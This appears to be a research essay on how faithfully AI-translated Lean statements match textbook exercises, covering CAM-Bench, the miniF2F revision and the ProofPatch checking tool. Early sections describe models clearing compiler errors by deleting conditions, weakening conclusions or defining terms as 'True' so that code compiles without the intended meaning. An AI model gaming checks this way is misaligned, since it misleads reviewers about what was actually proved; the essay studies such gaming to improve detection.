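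Many compiler repairs are harmless. In Exercise 3.7(b), Lean rejected the notation for a sum, and the model replaced it with `Finset.sum S p`, which means the same thing. But a model can also remove an error by deleting whatever caused it. If it deletes a condition that has a type error, the reviewer asks for the condition back, the model restores it, and the same error returns. To break such cycles, the pipeline gives the model the latest feedback along with a limited history of each block's recent attempts, error messages and reasons for rejection.

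The pipeline also rejects rewrites that weaken a conclusion, drop a quantifier or strengthen an assumption. The first theorem of Exercise 3.12 concludes that $B^TA^{-1}B$ meets the constraint and that no matrix that meets it has a smaller trace. Without the first half, the theorem would still compile and be true, but it would prove only a lower bound on the trace, not that $B^TA^{-1}B$ is a solution.

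This ban makes sense only if each Lean draft is compared with the approved text. The right correction to Exercise 9.4(a) replaced an empty hypothesis with a real one, which strengthened an assumption relative to the previous Lean draft. If each draft had been compared with the previous one instead, the ban would have blocked this correction.

The translation prompt forbids some less obvious shortcuts, such as defining a term as `True` or putting a theorem's conclusion into the structure that describes an algorithm. Everything in that structure is taken as given, so if it included convergence, proving that the algorithm converges would take one line. But the prompt also lets the model weaken or strengthen a statement "minimally" if Lean's types require it. Even a small change can matter, so the model should at least have to record it for the reviewer.

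In the final review of each declaration, the reviewing model classified 92.5% of the candidates as usable. Long and colleagues excluded the other 7.5% unless someone corrected them and they passed a new check. The 92.5% is a pass rate, not a measure of how many released statements are correct. If the reviewer caught 80% of the defective declarations and never rejected a sound one, about 9.4% of the candidates were defective, and about 2% of those that passed still are, or about 20 in a benchmark of 1,000. The 80% is an assumption, and some of the rejections were probably mistaken, which would make the number of remaining defects smaller.

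This review also compares the Lean code with the approved target statement, not with the book. A faithful translation of the approved statement for Exercise 7.4 would pass, even though the repair had replaced the book's question about storage with a one-line identity. A final check of the Lean file against the printed exercise would give reviewers another chance to catch such changes.

### How far compiling overstates faithfulness

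Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between compiling and being faithful for eight systems, which translated up to 227 university-level textbook statements. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and both of their model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted it. For every system, more translations compiled than passed, and the gap ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The table shows two of these systems, a version of GPT-5.2 with compiler feedback as its only tool, and two later models that only GPT-5.2 judged:

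| System | Compiled, out of 227 | Accepted as faithful | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no tools | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 with compiler feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback, search and a drafting model | 198 | 131 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no tools | 214 | 189 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no tools | 218 | 189 | 29 |

Of the 67 translations rejected in the third row, 54 contained real errors, so that system turned nearly a quarter of the statements into Lean code that compiled but had the wrong meaning.

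Compiler feedback caused much of this. Averaged over the combinations of other tools, it raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but the share that the judges accepted as faithful by only 27.2. The judges therefore rejected nearly half of the additional translations that compiled.

One error was in a theorem about when an analytic function $g$ has a logarithm. One of its conditions is that $g$ takes every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without passing through zero. The Lean version said only that some shrinkable loop exists. A constant loop always does, so the condition added nothing, like the hypothesis in Exercise 9.4(a).

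Among runs with compiler feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Difficult statements need more steps, so the extra steps may not have caused the errors, but long runs were still a warning sign. CAM-Bench already saves its repair histories, so a benchmark builder could use them to have a person check the most heavily repaired blocks first.

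For the two newest models, the gap mostly reflects the judge's mistakes, since only four of the 54 rejections were due to translation errors. The models' real error rate may still be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The models may also have seen these public textbooks in training.

The errors that remain can be hard to see. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 had to count the group structures on a set of $n$ elements. Lean automatically filled in the default multiplication for that set instead of each group's own operation, so the theorem gave a count of 1 for every $n$, which is too low for $n = 4$.

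### The revision of miniF2F

Errors like these can stay in a popular benchmark for years. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked all 488 problems of miniF2F by hand and corrected more than 300 Lean statements. They found 16 statements that nobody could prove, 88 that were simpler than the original problem and 81 that were much simpler. If these groups don't overlap, they make up 38% of the benchmark.

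The annotators of ConsistencyCheck had found errors in only 16.4% of miniF2F's statements. Different standards probably explain much of the difference, because some of the simplifications are debatable. For example, the Lean version of a problem from the 1990 AIME, an American competition, assumed that the denominators of its three fractions were nonzero. Ospanov and colleagues removed those assumptions because the original problem doesn't state them and the theorem is true without them. CAM-Bench's rules would allow them. In Exercise 7.2, by contrast, the nonzero denominator is essential, so a builder has to check such conditions one at a time.

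Other simplifications are clear-cut. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. The Lean version included only the inequality.

The corrections lowered the provers' scores. Ospanov and colleagues made two revised versions, and on the easier one the best prover they tested, Goedel-V2, fell from 82.0% to 74.2% on the test half. Of the 81 much simpler statements, it proved 73 before correction and 55 after. Of the 16 that had been impossible to prove, it proved 9 after correction. The old scores were too high because miniF2F had far more statements that were too easy than impossible ones.

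### Checks that need no opinion

Lean can settle some questions about a statement without anyone judging what it was supposed to mean:

- If Lean accepts a proof of the negation, the statement is false.
- If the hypotheses lead to a contradiction, the statement is true only because it covers no cases.
- If a hypothesis follows from the others, it excludes nothing.
- If the conclusion follows without one of the hypotheses, that hypothesis is unnecessary, though it may be unnecessary in the book too.

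The third check would have exposed Exercise 9.4(a) at once, since setting $A = 1$ proves the faulty hypothesis for any points.

Ospanov and colleagues used a proof of the negation on a problem about cube roots, which asks for a proof that if

$$r^{1/3} + \frac{1}{r^{1/3}} = 3, \quad\text{then}\quad r^3 + \frac{1}{r^3} = 5778.$$

In school mathematics, the cube root of −8 is −2. Mathlib defines powers in a way that suits more advanced work, and its value for $(-8)^{1/3}$ is 1. For negative $r$, its value for $r^{1/3}$ is half the cube root of $|r|$. If $t$ is the cube root of $|r|$, the hypothesis becomes $t/2 + 2/t = 3$, which $t = 3 + \sqrt5$ satisfies. Then $r$ is about −143.6, so $r^3 + 1/r^3$ is negative and can't be 5778. Ospanov and colleagues wrote a formal proof from a negative counterexample, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone reads the problem. A person still has to work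 out whether the error is in the translation, the rewrite or the book.

Lean can also compare two translations of the same text. Zhang and colleagues took 183 pairs of accepted translations and used a program to search for proofs that the two statements in each pair implied each other. It found them for 113 pairs, 67 of which used different Lean encodings. The other 70 are undecided, because a failed search doesn't show that two statements differ. A builder could have two models translate every target statement and ask a person to read the pairs without an equivalence proof. This wouldn't catch a mistake that both models made.

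Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, turned several of these checks into a tool. For each statement, it looks for a counterexample, tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, and tries to prove the conclusion with each hypothesis removed in turn. They ran it on 1,527 compiling statements with labels for faithfulness, most of them translations of textbook exercises, and compared it with a model judge, Qwen3.5-122B:

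| Method | Statements flagged | Flags that were right | Unfaithful statements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample or contradiction | 47 | 96% | about 5% |
| The same, plus unnecessary hypotheses | 85 | 88% | 8% |
| Model judge | 906 | about 87% | 87% |

The checks are reliable when they flag a statement, but they miss more than nine in ten unfaithful statements. Most of the missed statements are true and consistent but express the wrong claim, which only a comparison with the text can show.

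Even the two apparent mistakes in the first row may not be mistakes, because both statements are false when $n = 0$, although they are labelled faithful. The judge was much less reliable on the 143 graduate-level statements for which it gave a usable verdict. It flagged 78, 40 of them correctly, while the wider set of checks flagged eight, seven of them correctly.

Combining the two methods helped little. Adding the checks' results to the judge's prompt barely changed its accuracy, from 84.5% to 84.0%. Letting a counterexample or contradiction override the judge changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better. The checks are still worth running because they take little compute and a proved counterexample establishes that a statement is false.

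### When a definition changes after the review

A theorem's meaning can change while its text stays the same. In Exercise 3.12, the first theorem takes the condition that $A$ is positive definite from the structure for the minimization problem. If someone later deletes that condition from the structure, the theorem's text doesn't change and the file may well still compile, but the theorem is now false. For example, if $A = 0$ and $B = 1$, no $X$ meets the constraint, so there is no solution. Anyone who checked only whether the theorem's text had changed would keep the old approval.

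ProofPatch attaches a record, called a receipt, to each review decision. The receipt contains fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the statement and every project definition on which the statement depends. The tool computes them after Lean has expanded the notation and filled in everything left implicit, so the receipt stays valid if only the notation changes. If a definition changes, the reviewer must review every theorem that depends on it again. A reviewer can also lock a statement so that the tool blocks any edit that changes its meaning.

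Che and colleagues tested the receipts on 229 pairs of consecutive versions of Mathlib files, with an artificial receipt on each of 12,898 theorems. ProofPatch sent 118 theorems back for re-review. Comparing only the text of each theorem missed 78 of those and sent back 54 others unnecessarily. A more thorough text comparison missed only one but sent back 1,831. The test counted a theorem as changed if Lean did not treat its old and new versions as equal by definition, so many of the 118 approvals may still have been right.

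In 344 runs in which a model edited Lean files, no edit that changed a locked statement or left a `sorry` in the file was accepted.

Moving to a new version of Lean is harder. Long and colleagues provide an updated edition of CAM-Bench for each minor version of Lean they support. ProofPatch would send every receipt back for review after such an update, since a new version of Lean or Mathlib could change the meaning of any statement. That is safe, but it means reviewing all 1,000 targets again. It would take less work to rerun the automatic checks on everything and have people read only a random sample and any statement that needed editing.

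### Whether unsolved exercises are hard or misstated

The results that Long and colleagues published in May 2026 left most exercises unsolved:

| Model | Exercises solved in Lean |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as an agent with Lean tools | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.3% |

All but the agent had up to 32 attempts at each proof. Two specialized systems did better on a random sample of 200 exercises, with eight hours for each. M2F solved 143 and Aristotle 125. Current models are considerably stronger than those in the table, so these scores are probably out of date.

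The models without the agent setup did far better in ordinary language, where a model grader accepted 70% to 84% of their proofs on the first attempt. This suggests that the models can do the mathematics, but it can't show that the Lean theorem is true, because they were proving the target statement rather than its Lean version.

M2F proved 143 of the 200 sampled exercises in Lean, so at least that many are provable as stated and at most 57 have a false theorem. The real number of false theorems is surely much smaller, but it can't be determined from the published analysis of failures. Long and colleagues sorted the 57 failures into overlapping categories. They put 39 under planning a long proof, 31 under missing or misused library results, and 26 under Lean's types and notation. There is no category for false statements, so a failed attempt to prove one would probably count as an unfinished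 proof.

The scoring rules also hide such cases. A model gets credit only for proving the original statement, so one that finds a counterexample scores the same as one that finds nothing. A better test would also give the provers the negation of every unsolved theorem, with the same time limit. A proof of the negation would show that the original statement is false. If the provers can prove neither version, the exercise is probably hard, although it could still be misstated.

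The solved exercises need checking as well. M2F finished 102 of its 143 in under half an hour. Any translation that lost the difficult part of its exercise is probably among these 102, so they are a good place to start comparing the Lean files with the book.

Users will find some of these errors and need somewhere to report them. *Formal Conjectures* encourages people to flag or correct faulty statements publicly on GitHub. The CAM-Bench page directs bug reports to email, so other users cannot see which items are in dispute.
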